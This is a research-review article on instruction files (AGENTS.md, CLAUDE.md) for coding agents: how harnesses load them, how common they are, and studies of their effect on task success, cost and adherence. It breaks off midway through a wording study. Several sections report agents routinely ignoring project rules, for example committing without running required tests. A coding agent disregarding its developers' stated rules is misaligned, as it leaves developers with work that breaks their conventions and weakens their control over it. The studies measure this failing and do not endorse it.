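# Concise standing instructions and how well they steer agents over long tasks

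## What is a standing instruction file, and how does an agent receive it?

A standing instruction file is a text file that software developers write for a coding agent, which is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests its changes in a loop, with little human intervention. It is usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Developers use it for instructions they would otherwise have to repeat at the start of every job, such as how to run the tests or which folders to leave alone. Most coding agents accept the AGENTS.md format, whose maintainers call it a "README for agents" on its website, after the README file in which programmers introduce a project to other people.

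These files matter more when developers supervise the agent less. A developer who watches every edit can correct the agent immediately, but one who hands over a task of several hours or days has to write the corrections in advance, without knowing what will come up. Armies have long had a similar problem with subordinates they can't reach, and many address it with a commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose. Whether a few lines of text can guide a coding agent in a similar way depends partly on how the model receives them.

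### The loop, the window and the session

A language model alone turns text into more text. The program around it, called the harness, supplies the instructions and tools and carries out the actions the model requests. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex CLI, from OpenAI, are harnesses. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer who works on the loop, describes how it runs. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request and other material and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

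The prompt grows with every step. Models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, including its own output. Anthropic lists a window of up to 1 million tokens for its recent models as of November 2026. When the history of a long run approaches the limit, the harness replaces it with a summary. Developers call this compaction.

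A session is one continuous run of an agent. The agent appears to remember earlier parts of a session, but the model retains nothing between calls, so the harness keeps a transcript and resends it each time. Bolin calls Codex's requests "stateless", meaning that each one carries the conversation so far. A new session starts with an empty transcript, and earlier corrections are lost unless someone wrote them down. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the instruction files that people write and the notes that the model writes for itself carry over between sessions. The harness loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's notes.

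### From the disk to the prompt

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code looks for instruction files in several places and orders them from the broadest scope to the narrowest.

| Scope | Where the file sits | Whose work it affects | When the harness loads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | A system folder that the IT department manages | Every user in the organisation | At launch |
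| User | `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` | One person, in all projects | At launch |
| Project | `CLAUDE.md` in the project's top folder | Everyone on the project | At launch |
| Local | `CLAUDE.local.md`, next to the project file | One person, in one project | At launch |
| Subfolder | `CLAUDE.md` in a folder below the starting point | Anyone whose agent works in that folder | When the model reads a file there |

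When a developer starts Claude Code in a folder such as `shop/payments/`, the harness walks up the folder tree, finds `shop/CLAUDE.md` and `shop/payments/CLAUDE.md`, and joins them in that order, so that the text closest to the work comes last. Anthropic explains that a narrower file adds to a broader one rather than replacing it. A file in `shop/payments/refunds/` enters the context window only when the model opens something in that folder. If the project has an AGENTS.md and no CLAUDE.md, Claude Code loads the AGENTS.md instead. Anthropic dates this behavior to version 2.1.277, and in June 2026 developers still had to import the file by hand.

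The joined text then enters the conversation in "a user message immediately after the system prompt", according to Anthropic's help page *Give Claude context*. The system prompt contains the vendor's instructions on behaviour, tool use and formatting, and the user never sees it. The developer's request comes after the instruction files, followed by the model's messages, the contents of the files the agent opens and the output of its commands. The harness does not reread the instruction files from disk at each turn. If a developer edits one during a session, the change takes effect at the next compaction or when the developer opens the file through the `/memory` command, and otherwise only in the next session.

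Anthropic's *Explore the context window* walks through a small bug fix with representative token counts. The system prompt takes 4,200 tokens, the developer's personal CLAUDE.md 320, the project's CLAUDE.md 1,800, and the one-sentence request about a login bug 45. At that point the two instruction files make up about 27 percent of what is in the window. The agent then opens four source files, which add 6,900 tokens, and runs the tests, which adds 1,200. By the time it reports the bug fixed, the window holds roughly 19,700 tokens and the instruction files' share has dropped to 11 percent. This job took a few minutes, and in a session of many hours the same 2,120 tokens can become a very small share of the window.

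Codex works in much the same way. According to Bolin, every item in the prompt has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. In decreasing priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. The vendor's system message, the tool definitions and the model's base instructions come first. The rules about file permissions come next and have the developer role. The "user instructions", which the harness gathers from several sources and places in order from general to specific, have the user role, as does the request that the person types. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, names AGENTS.md among these inputs in its summary of Bolin's post. In both harnesses, the project's file therefore enters the prompt at the same level as the person's messages, below the vendor's instructions.

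When the file and the request conflict, the user's explicit instruction should take precedence, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains the AGENTS.md format. If several files conflict, the one closest to the work takes precedence. Claude Code, at least, has no mechanism that deletes the overridden instruction, so both remain in the context window. Anthropic warns that when two rules contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily.

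An agent may also do some of its work without the file. Claude Code can pass part of a task to a subagent, a helper with a separate context window. Most subagents load their own copy of the project's CLAUDE.md, but the built-in ones for exploring code and planning skip it to save space.

### Context without enforcement

Anthropic states that Claude treats instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration", and that there is "no guarantee of strict compliance", especially where instructions are vague or in conflict. Claude Code can enforce rules through hooks and permission settings, which apply regardless of what the model outputs. A hook is a command that the harness itself runs at a fixed point, such as before every commit (a saved set of changes to the code). A permission setting can block a tool or a folder outright. An instruction file works only by influencing the model's output,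 which also depends on everything else in the context window.

On its help page, Anthropic likens the file to the briefing that a team would give "a capable new teammate on their first morning". The comparison fits the contents well enough, but the agent needs the briefing again every session, while a human colleague needs it once and then learns on the job.

### How many projects have one

In *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, Sharma (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Washington, counted the files using the code search on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's public code. On November 27, 2026, the search returned 1.4 million AGENTS.md files, up from about 20,000 in August 2025. Sharma excluded copied and archived projects, but the figure still counts files rather than projects, and a large project can hold many. About 719,000 of the files are at the top level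 of a repository (a project's folder together with its history of changes), so at least that many repositories have one. There were 1.1 million CLAUDE.md files, up from 700,000 in September, and the two formats appear in nearly the same number of repositories.

A count across all of GitHub includes many small and personal projects, so Sharma also looked at the 100 repositories with the most stars, which users give to projects that interest them. Of these, 52 had at least one instruction file, up from 47 two months earlier, and the new ones included the Linux kernel. OpenAI, however, deleted the top-level AGENTS.md from its Codex repository at the end of September 2026, along with all the other local guidance for agents there, even though Codex is itself a harness that loads such files for other people's projects. This is a single exception to a steep rise. The rise shows that developers expect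 the files to help, but it doesn't establish that they do.

AI now writes some of the changes to instruction files. In the same group of popular projects, the share of changes with a declared AI author rose from 6 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 22 percent in October and November 2026. These figures exclude one project that accounted for a quarter of the AI-written changes. Sharma calls the counts a lower bound because they miss undeclared AI help.

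### What developers write in them

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories, written for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. Most are about a page or two long, with a median of 485 words for Claude Code, about 336 for Codex and 535 for Copilot. Two inspectors sorted a sample of 332 files by hand into 16 topics, and a third settled their disagreements, which affected about a fifth of the labels.

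The files mostly cover the topics of a technical manual. Testing appears in 75.9 percent of them, how to write the code in 70.8 percent and the architecture of the system in 68.1 percent. Security appears in only 14.8 percent and performance in 14.5 percent. Instructions about the agent's own role or behaviour appear in 24.1 percent, though this figure somewhat overstates their frequency because the category also covers how to connect other AI tools. The files also tend to grow. In a sample of 100 later edits, 66 added instructions and at most 19 removed any.

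Classifying lines by topic doesn't show what each line requires the agent to do. A passage on testing might give the location of the tests or instruct the agent to run them. Blume's comparison of ten well-known AGENTS.md files comes closer to showing this. The files contain an average of about twelve phrases such as "never" and "do not", and OpenAI's Codex file had 35 before its removal. The file for Astro, a tool for building websites, instead opens with four instructions on how to behave before writing any code, including to think first and keep things simple.

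### Five kinds of line

For the question of how well such files steer an agent, it helps to sort lines by what they demand. Here is an invented file for an invented payments service, with one line of each kind:

```
The code that charges cards is in src/charges/.
Run `make test` before every commit.
Never edit the files in migrations/.
If a request looks wrong, say so before acting.
Purpose of this service's safeguards: never charge a customer twice.
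```

The opening line is a fact. It requires no action and saves the agent a search, but it becomes false if someone moves the folder. The line with `make test` is a rule, which names an action and when to take it, so an observer can count how many commits in the agent's record had a test run before them. The line about `migrations/` is a prohibition. An observer can count breaches of it, although a clean record may only mean that the agent never had a reason to work in the folder. A developer who cares enough about the rule or the prohibition can enforce it without relying on the model, using a hook that runs the tests or a permission setting that blocks the folder.

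"If a request looks wrong, say so before acting" describes a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way across situations that no rule lists. Nobody can list every way a request might be wrong, so the model has to use its judgment, which no permission setting can replace. This disposition is also harder to measure, because a researcher has to deliberately give the agent a faulty request and see what it does.

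The last line, "Never charge a customer twice", is a purpose. It is worded as a prohibition, but it describes an outcome for customers, not an action the agent might take. The agent has to work out which changes to the code would cause a double charge. Real files sometimes combine a purpose with their rules. The file for LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, which Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues reproduce in part, lists checks to make before changing the public interface, followed by the question "Would this change break someone's code if they used it last week?"

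Suppose a developer asks the agent to make the payments service retry a card charge whenever the card company fails to respond within five seconds. Nothing in the fact, the rule or the prohibition forbids this. But the charge may have gone through despite the missing response, in which case a retry would take the money twice. An agent that applies the purpose would attach a unique key to each charge so that the card company can recognise a repeat. An agent with the disposition would raise the problem before writing anything. Only these last two lines of the file help in a case like this, where its author foresaw neither the request nor the flaw in it.

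Dispositions also fit the vendor's advice least well. Anthropic recommends instructions "concrete enough to verify", such as "Run npm test before committing" rather than "Test your changes". Facts, rules and prohibitions can meet that standard. A developer could also make the disposition verifiable, for example by telling the agent to ask before changing any code that charges cards, but the new line would no longer cover faulty requests about anything else.

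## Do coding agents follow these files, and does their work improve?

Researchers have to measure adherence (whether the agent does what the instruction file tells it to do) separately from task success (whether the finished code works). A coding agent can follow every instruction and still write code that doesn't work, or ignore the file and still fix the bug. Task success is easier to measure because programming benchmarks already exist for it.

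### Task success with and without a file

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same programming tasks with and without an instruction file. The team, from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, ran two OpenAI models in Codex, GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5.1 Mini. It ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code and Qwen3-30B-Coder in a third harness, Qwen Code. Each task came from a change that a project's developers had made. The researchers restored the code to its state before the change, described the problem to the agent, and counted a success if the agent's version passed all the tests.

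The researchers used two sets of tasks. SWE-bench Lite is an established benchmark of 300 tasks from 11 popular Python projects. None of these projects had an instruction file, so each agent generated one with its harness's setup command. To study files that developers had written, the researchers built CTXbench, which has 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python projects. An AI model wrote its task descriptions and tests, and the researchers inspected them by hand. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

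| Benchmark | Instruction file | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 Mini | Qwen3-30B-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | None | 59.9 | 56.6 | 47.7 | 31.1 |
| SWE-bench Lite | Generated | 58.7 | 54.4 | 47.6 | 32.4 |
| CTXbench | None | 73.2 | 65.2 | 54.3 | 45.7 |
| CTXbench | Generated | 65.2 | 68.1 | 50.7 | 47.1 |
| CTXbench | Developer-written | 70.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 53.6 |

On average, generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite and by about 2 points on CTXbench, while developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences is statistically significant. If developer-written files had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap of 2.4 points or more in about 21 percent of experiments. The only significant difference is that developer-written files did about 4 points better than generated ones (p = 0.038). Results for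 single models are noisier, because each agent tried each task once. Each CTXbench figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so Sonnet 4.5's drop of 8 points with a generated file could easily be mostly luck.

Many readers know *Evaluating AGENTS.md* from earlier, firmer-sounding claims. In March 2026, InfoQ reported that generated files "degrade performance" by 3 percent on average and that human-written ones improve it by 4 percent. An earlier version of the paper's abstract said that the files "tend to reduce task success rates". The current version of the paper says only that the files do not generally improve success, and its data are compatible with a small benefit or a small harm.

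In July 2026, Khatri, an independent researcher, tested two agents with newer models, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 (*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, 2026). Codex attempted 17 tasks from three Python projects, and Claude Code attempted 15 of them. The agents worked under three conditions: with no project guidance, with the whole AGENTS.md in the prompt, or with a set of topic pages in the project folder and a hint in the prompt to consult them. Each agent repeated each task three times per condition, which gave 288 runs with a valid result.

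Claude Code passed 53.3 percent of its runs without guidance and 55.6 percent with either the full file or the topic pages. Codex passed 58.8 percent without guidance, 56.9 percent with the full file and 52.9 percent with the topic pages. Khatri's bounds put any difference between the conditions below 10 percentage points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex, but they are loose, and Khatri calls them descriptive. With 17 tasks, the experiment had a 43 percent chance of missing even a true effect of 30 points. Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. The experiment therefore rules out a dramatic benefit on these tasks, but it could not have detected a gain of 2 or 3 points like the one in Zurich.

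### Why the files rarely turned a failure into a success

Khatri examined four near misses, runs in which the agent's code failed one to four of the hidden tests. In one, the agent was asked to renew a login token before it expired but wrote code that tried again after a request had failed. In another, the agent knew from the code which arguments the program should reject but implemented the check incorrectly. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked implementation skill, not knowledge of the project.

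To test this, Khatri reran two of the near misses under all three conditions on both agents. Codex failed all 18 of its runs. Claude Code failed every run of the task about rejected arguments. On the login task, it passed two of three runs without guidance, one of three with the full file and none of three with the topic pages. These are far too few runs to show that the file did harm, but the file clearly did not fix the failures.

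Four failures are weak evidence for a general explanation, and the login case is less clear-cut than Khatri suggests. A line such as "renew tokens before they expire" would have pointed the agent to the right design. There was no reason for the project's real file to include that line, because it was written for all future tasks rather than this one. Khatri leaves open whether a file written for a specific task would help.

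Gloaguen and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the files often repeat what the agent can find elsewhere. Of the 12 developer-written files in CTXbench, 8 contain an overview of the code, which should help an agent find its way around. However, the instruction files did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps any agent took before it first opened a file that the original developers had changed. GPT-5.1 Mini took longer with them, because it ran several commands to find the instruction file and then read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already put the text in its context window.

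The team also deleted all other documentation, including example code, from the CTXbench projects and reran every agent except Claude Code. Generated files then raised the success rate by 2.7 percent on average. This suggests that the files help agents most in projects with little other documentation, which may be why some developers report large improvements. It is also consistent with the better results from developer-written files, which are more likely to contain information missing from the rest of the project.

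### Time and money

In the Zurich study, the files barely changed success rates but raised costs. Generated files raised the average cost per task by 20 percent on SWE-bench Lite and 23 percent on CTXbench, and developer-written files raised it by about 19 percent, all statistically significant increases. Agents with a file ran more tests, searched more and read more. With a developer-written file, GPT-5.2 also used 20 percent more reasoning tokens (the text a model produces while working out what to do).

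Instructions about testing account for part of the extra cost, apparently because the agent followed them and ran tests. When the researchers removed these instructions from the generated files and reran GPT-5.2 on CTXbench, the average cost per task fell from 47 cents to 37, while the success rate hardly changed (68.1 percent before, 66.7 after).

An earlier paper, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), seems to point the other way, but the researchers did not measure whether the code was correct. They ran Codex with gpt-5.2-codex on 124 past changes from 10 projects, each time with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median run took 70 seconds instead of 99, or 28.6 percent less, and median output tokens fell by 16.6 percent. The researchers checked 50 of the tasks to make sure the agent had made a real attempt, which would catch an empty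 answer but not a wrong one.

The results seem to conflict partly because Lulla and colleagues measured time and tokens, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues measured steps and dollars. Output is only one or two percent of the tokens in Lulla's runs, because the harness resends the growing transcript at every step. The median total of input and output tokens rose slightly with the file, from about 223,700 to 226,600. A run can therefore be faster and produce less text without processing fewer tokens overall.

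The rest of the conflict is real, because OpenAI counts reasoning as output. GPT-5.2's extra reasoning in the Zurich study is therefore hard to reconcile with the 20 percent fall in mean output tokens that Lulla and colleagues found for a closely related model. Differences in the tasks may explain some of the conflict. Lulla's team included only changes of at most 100 lines in at most five files, while the changes in CTXbench average 119 lines and run to almost 2,000. The instruction files were also selected differently, as Lulla's team kept only those that described the project, its structure and its conventions. They suspect that such descriptions save the agent from exploring, but the Zurich study's count of the steps an agent took before reaching the first relevant file doesn't support this.

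Khatri's alternative explanation for the disagreement, that one team tested Codex and the other Claude models, can't be right as stated, because two of the four agents in the Zurich study ran on Codex. In Khatri's own tests, Codex with GPT-5.5 made the same number of tool calls in all three conditions, and its time and output tokens differed by less than 4 percent. For Claude Code, the effect varied with the project. The instruction file for one project, a compiler called opshin, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per run without the file, 2.4 times with the file in the prompt, and 1.7 times with the topic page. Its runs were also about 24 percent shorter with guidance. Khatri found this pattern after the fact and in only five tasks, so it is tentative. On a project with a fast test suite, guidance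 made the runs longer.

These findings are compatible if a file's effect on cost depends on its contents. An instruction to test thoroughly makes an agent slower and more expensive, while a warning about slow tests can make it faster. In both cases the file changed how the agent worked, regardless of any effect on the success rate.

### Adherence in real projects

The Zurich team's records of each agent's actions give more direct evidence that agents follow these files. Agents used uv, a program that installs Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. For tools specific to one project, the figures were 2.5 and less than 0.05. Projects whose files mention a tool are also set up to use it, so the file doesn't account for the whole gap. But adding a file to the same set of tasks also increased the use of such tools, so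 agents that fail their tasks aren't failing because they ignore the file.

Instructions that name a tool are easy to follow, though, and benchmark tasks differ from everyday work. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,541 commits that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex made in 268 public projects, matching each commit with the version of the instruction file in force at the time. The study grouped commits by agent, not by model version, so its results can't be tied to particular models.

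Most of the text in the files could not be checked this way. An AI model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from 621 versions of the files. Of these, 8,726 were both explicit and concrete enough to act on. Only 6,552 would leave a trace in the resulting files. An instruction such as "run the linter" (a program that checks code for style and errors) would not, because a commit looks the same whether or not the agent ran it. A second AI model then wrote small programs to check compliance and produced an acceptable one for 4,123 instructions. Half of those never applied to any commit. That left 2,053 instructions the researchers could judge, or 13.8 percent of the candidates.

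For each of these instructions, they calculated a compliance rate, which is the share of commits touching a relevant type of file in which the agent followed the instruction. The average rate was 59.8 percent, but few instructions were near it. Of the instructions, 54.4 percent were followed in every applicable commit, 37.3 percent in none, and 8.3 percent in only some.

Small samples exaggerate this split. The median instruction had three applicable commits, and about a quarter had just one, so their rate could only be 0 or 100 percent. Yet among instructions with at least five applicable commits, 86 percent were still at one extreme or the other. The checking programs are a more serious problem. One of the researchers inspected 94 of them and found that 27 did not implement the instruction correctly. The most common fault was to treat an example in the file, such as a specific file name,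 as a requirement, which makes the program fail nearly every commit. Many others report compliance when they find nothing to check. Together, these two faults would produce the pattern that the study found, with some instructions always followed and others never. Agents probably do ignore some instructions routinely, but 37 percent is not a reliable estimate of how many.

Agents followed instructions about how to write the code more often (63.6 percent) than instructions about testing (49.2 percent), and Copilot complied more often (66.0 percent) than Claude Code (52.2 percent). Both differences remained when the researchers left out instructions with few commits. But the files written for the two agents contain different instructions, so the gap between Copilot and Claude Code may not be due to the agents themselves.

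### Following a rule or doing it anyway

Another limitation is that, even with better checking programs, researchers cannot tell from real commits whether an instruction changed what the agent did. If a file asks for descriptive variable names and the agent uses them, it might have done so anyway. Voria and colleagues acknowledge that they never see what the agent would have done without the instruction.

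In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish following a rule from doing the same thing by default. They gave 12 models 60 multi-turn coding tasks, with 25 to 35 rules per task. To learn the models' defaults, they also ran tasks with a rule withheld, and used their own judgment where they had no usable run. Counting each rule once for every run in which it applied, they found compliance rates from 72.1 percent for StepFun 3.5 to 85.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Every model did worse on rules that go against the models' defaults, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points, with rates from 66.1 to 78.6 percent.

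Ordinary compliance rates therefore somewhat overstate how well the models follow instructions, but even the weakest model followed about two thirds of the rules that it would not have followed by default. The researchers spread the rules over system prompts, project files, tool descriptions and users' messages, so the figures do not describe instruction files alone. Another model, GPT-5.2, helped decide most of the verdicts. In a smaller test with conflicting instructions, the models tended to follow rules in project files over those in tool descriptions.

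A larger experiment compares agents' behaviour with and without the rules at hand. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-CC, a benchmark built from the developer documentation of 12 open-source projects. It has 823 mandatory policies, each with a program that checks both the finished work and the record of the agent's actions. Two software engineers judged about 87 percent of a sample of these programs correct. The agents had to fix a problem, commit the change and write the text that would accompany it when submitted to the project. Four models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5, worked through 500 tasks in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands.

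In one condition, agents received links to the documentation and were told to consult it; in the other, they were told to read a local text file containing the policies. Both differ somewhat from an AGENTS.md file, which the harness loads automatically. An average of 22.6 policies applied to each run. In runs that solved the task, agents broke an average of 7.7 policies with links alone and 6.6 with the local file. About half of the breaches were in how the agents worked, such as committing without running the tests, so an inspection of the finished code would miss them.

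These counts treat a policy as unbroken if the checking program lacked the evidence to decide. When those cases are excluded and unsolved tasks are included, agents with only the links broke 43.1 percent of the applicable policies. The corresponding compliance rate, which counts each policy once for every run in which it applied, rose by nearly 9 percentage points with the local file, from 55.7 to 64.4 percent in mini-SWE-agent and from 58.2 to 67.0 percent in OpenHands.

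The links condition came close to a test without any instructions, because agents tried to open the documentation in only 28.9 percent of runs and obtained any policy text in 12.6 percent. They still complied with more than half of the policies, presumably from habit or from what the models had learned in training about these well-known projects. With the local file, compliance in OpenHands rose only from 84.2 to 85.9 percent on programming style, but from 63.4 to 90.1 percent on commit conventions. One such convention, from the web toolkit Django, is to write the first line of a commit message in the past tense and end it with a full stop. Most projects prefer the opposite, so an agent is unlikely to get this right unless told.

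Some uncommon rules were harder to convey. Compliance with policies on AI-assisted contributions, such as disclosing which AI tools were used, rose only from 20.6 to 30.7 percent. Gains also depended on whether the model read the rules. In mini-SWE-agent, Kimi K2.5 opened the local file in 42.6 percent of runs and gained 1 percentage point, while GPT-5.6 Luna opened it every time and gained almost 16. Loading the file automatically would keep models from skipping it, but GPT-5.6 Luna still broke about a third of the policies that the checkers could grade, despite always opening the file.

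### Why an unchanged success rate says little about steering

In SWE-CC, compliance rose while the share of solved tasks barely changed, falling from 81.7 to 81.4 percent in mini-SWE-agent and from 83.9 to 83.1 percent in OpenHands. The share of solved tasks alone therefore does not show the policies' effect on compliance.

The tests behind these success rates check how the code behaves when it runs, but most of the policies cover other things. In one run, an agent solved a Django task and passed the entire test suite, but wrote its own new test with `assertTrue` where Django's guidelines require `assertIs`. The difference matters to Django's maintainers, but both versions work, so a benchmark that only runs tests can't detect it. Such a benchmark also misses violations of rules about commit messages, documentation and the choice of tools. If a rule requires the agent to refuse a task, obeying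 it would even lower the success rate.

An instruction can also change an agent's behaviour without changing the outcome of a task. An agent told to run more tests will find more mistakes only if it made mistakes that those tests can detect. If the code was already right, the extra runs cost money and change nothing, and if the agent can't solve the problem, they may only confirm that it failed. Most of Khatri's tasks were of these two kinds, since the agent either passed a given task every time or failed it every time, regardless of the guidance.

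The null result on task success still matters. A developer who writes an AGENTS.md hoping the agent will fix more bugs has little evidence that it will, at least for Python projects that already have good documentation. There is better evidence that the file gets agents to use the project's tools and respect its conventions, though they still miss many of the rules. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested how much the way a file is written matters by varying four features of file structure.

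In the studies of adherence, Voria and colleagues excluded instructions that a program could not check in the finished files, and Dang and colleagues excluded policies that call for subjective judgment. At least one of these methods could test the rule about `make test` and the ban on editing `migrations/` in the invented payments file, but neither could test "If a request looks wrong, say so before acting." The evidence on adherence is therefore strongest for instructions that a developer could often enforce with a hook instead.

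## Does a shorter or differently worded file work better?

Vendors generally advise developers to keep instruction files short. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per CLAUDE.md, because longer files take up more of the context window and "reduce adherence". Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, recommends a limit of 500 lines in its *Project Rules* documentation. Some products enforce much tighter limits. In January 2026 the Flutter team, which maintains Google's app-building toolkit, listed a maximum of 1,000 characters for the code-review tool CodeRabbit and 12,000 for Google's coding agent Antigravity.

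Some of the advice comes from experience. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI had Codex write an entire product of about a million lines of code. The team began with one big AGENTS.md but gave it up because it crowded out the task and the code, and its many "important" rules stopped standing out. The file also filled up with outdated rules, and the team couldn't check it automatically. Its replacement is about 100 lines long and mostly points to other documents.

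Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports a larger cut. The company removed over 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. But if those evaluations mainly test whether the code works, they provide little evidence of how well the models follow instructions. The company also changed the wording, for example by replacing a rule to write no comments by default with an instruction to match the surrounding code.

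The amount of text in a file is separate from the number of rules in force, though advice about length tends to confuse them. If a developer adds a 300-line description of the folders to the payments file, the agent has more to read but no more rules to follow. Adding thirty one-line rules instead would take up a tenth of the space but give the agent thirty more rules it could break.

### One rule in files of different lengths

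McMillan's *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* kept one rule constant and varied the file around it. The rule told the agent to begin the body of every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. After each session, a program checked the first line of each new or changed function, counting each function as one occasion to follow the rule. Without an instruction file, agents added the comment to none of 1,669 functions, so any comment in the other sessions was a response to the rule. A study of real commits can't establish that connection.

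The experiment covered 1,650 Claude Code sessions and 16,050 functions. Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a website template, with 50 sessions per condition split equally among five tasks. McMillan varied the file's length, the position of the rule, the number of instruction files, and whether another file contradicted the rule. The table gives Sonnet 4.6's compliance rates.

| Feature | Condition | Functions with the comment (%) |
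|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25 lines | 60.0 |
| | 100 lines | 65.2 |
| | 250 lines | 67.7 |
| | 500 lines | 64.0 |
| Position in a 250-line file | Line 2 | 67.7 |
| | Line 63 | 63.2 |
| | Line 128 | 64.0 |
| | Line 187 | 64.0 |
| | Line 250 | 61.8 |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md only | 67.7 |
| | With an AGENTS.md | 68.2 |
| | With an AGENTS.md and two subfolder files | 61.7 |
| Contradicting rule | Absent | 63.7 |
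| | Present | 64.1 |

None of these differences is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The shortest file had the lowest rate of the four lengths, contrary to what you would expect from the usual advice, but this could easily be chance.

A non-significant result may mean there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to find one. To tell these apart, McMillan calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The data were about 10 times as probable if length had no effect as if it had one, and about 19 times as probable if the contradiction had none. Under other reasonable starting assumptions, these ratios fell to about 5 and 4.5 at the lowest. However, the calculation for length tested for a steady trend from short to long, so it is weak evidence against an ideal length in the middle.

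The results for position and for splitting the file have no such support. Compliance was 5.9 percentage points lower with the rule on the last line than on line 2, but the margin of error was also 5.9 points, so the true difference could be anything from zero to almost 12. Putting an important rule near the top may still help. The 6-point drop with files in subfolders is about as uncertain. McMillan argues that the experiment rules out effects above about 6 points, but this figure is only the margin of error.

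The contradicting rule, in AGENTS.md, told the agent not to put comments inside function bodies. If the agent had picked one of the two rules arbitrarily, as Anthropic warns it may, compliance should have dropped. Perhaps the agent gives more weight to a demand for one exact comment than to a general preference for tidy code. This was only one pair of rules, and another might give a different result.

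The lengths in the experiment are realistic. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of instruction files, the median project has 818 words of instructions, and a tenth have more than 3,010. McMillan's 250-line file had roughly 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, so a 500-line file is probably longer than the instructions in about nine out of ten projects. The experiment can't show what happens with a 5,000-line file, which some large projects have.

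A more serious limitation is that the rule, adding a comment, takes no judgement and doesn't get in the way of the task. A long file might still make an agent less likely to run the full test suite before finishing, or to notice that a request looks wrong. McMillan wrote the surrounding text to resemble real instruction files, so it presumably contained other instructions, but the study didn't measure whether the agent followed them.

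Agents broke even this trivial rule about a third of the time, and how often they did so depended more on the task than on the file. Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 71.3 percent of functions when it built an analytics dashboard and to 45.1 percent when it reworked a sidebar. Compliance also differed between models given the same 250-line file, at 54.9 percent of functions for Claude Opus 4.6 and 67.7 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 82.0 percent in the sessions where it wrote code, but it ran on a newer version of Claude Code with different reasoning settings, so the improvement may not be due to the model.

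### Compliance falls as the agent writes more

The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6 percent on average with each additional function the agent wrote in a session. This was the largest effect McMillan measured, but the study had not set out to test it, and it emerged only during the analysis.

Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so a 5.6 percent fall in the odds lowers the compliance rate by less than 5.6 percentage points. An agent that adds the comment to two functions for every one it misses has odds of two to one, or a compliance rate of 67 percent. After one more function, the rate is about 65 percent. After ten more, the odds are 2 × 0.944¹⁰, or about 1.12 to one, and the rate is about 53 percent.

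The 5.6 percent is an average over tasks that differed greatly, so the real curve is less regular. The odds of compliance fell by about 17 percent per function on the dashboard and by 4.5 percent on the sidebar. In a task to add a login system, there was no overall trend because compliance fell early and then recovered. In sessions with at least one omission, the agent typically first left out the comment at the fourth function, but it still added the comment to 55 percent of the functions after that.

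Compliance also varied with the type of code. On the dashboard task, compliance in component files, which contain reusable parts of a page, fell from 98 percent among the first three functions to 14 percent from the sixteenth onwards. It stayed high throughout in files that define a whole page or its layout. Later functions tended to differ in size from earlier ones, so McMillan can't say whether the amount of code already written caused the decline. The decline also appeared with Opus 4.6 and in a second, larger codebase, so it is less likely to be due to chance, but the finding was unplanned and needs a separate experiment.

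The sessions were fairly short, with a median of 14 turns, so losing the rule through compaction is unlikely to explain the decline. If the decline is real, repeating the rule during the session or checking the code afterwards would help a developer more than trimming the file. McMillan recommends hooks for this but did not test them.

### The same rule in four wordings

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested wording with a Python version of the same comment. They took 86 tasks from CTXbench, the Zurich team's benchmark, and added one line to the end of each project's real instruction file. Four harness-model pairs each attempted every task three times with each wording.

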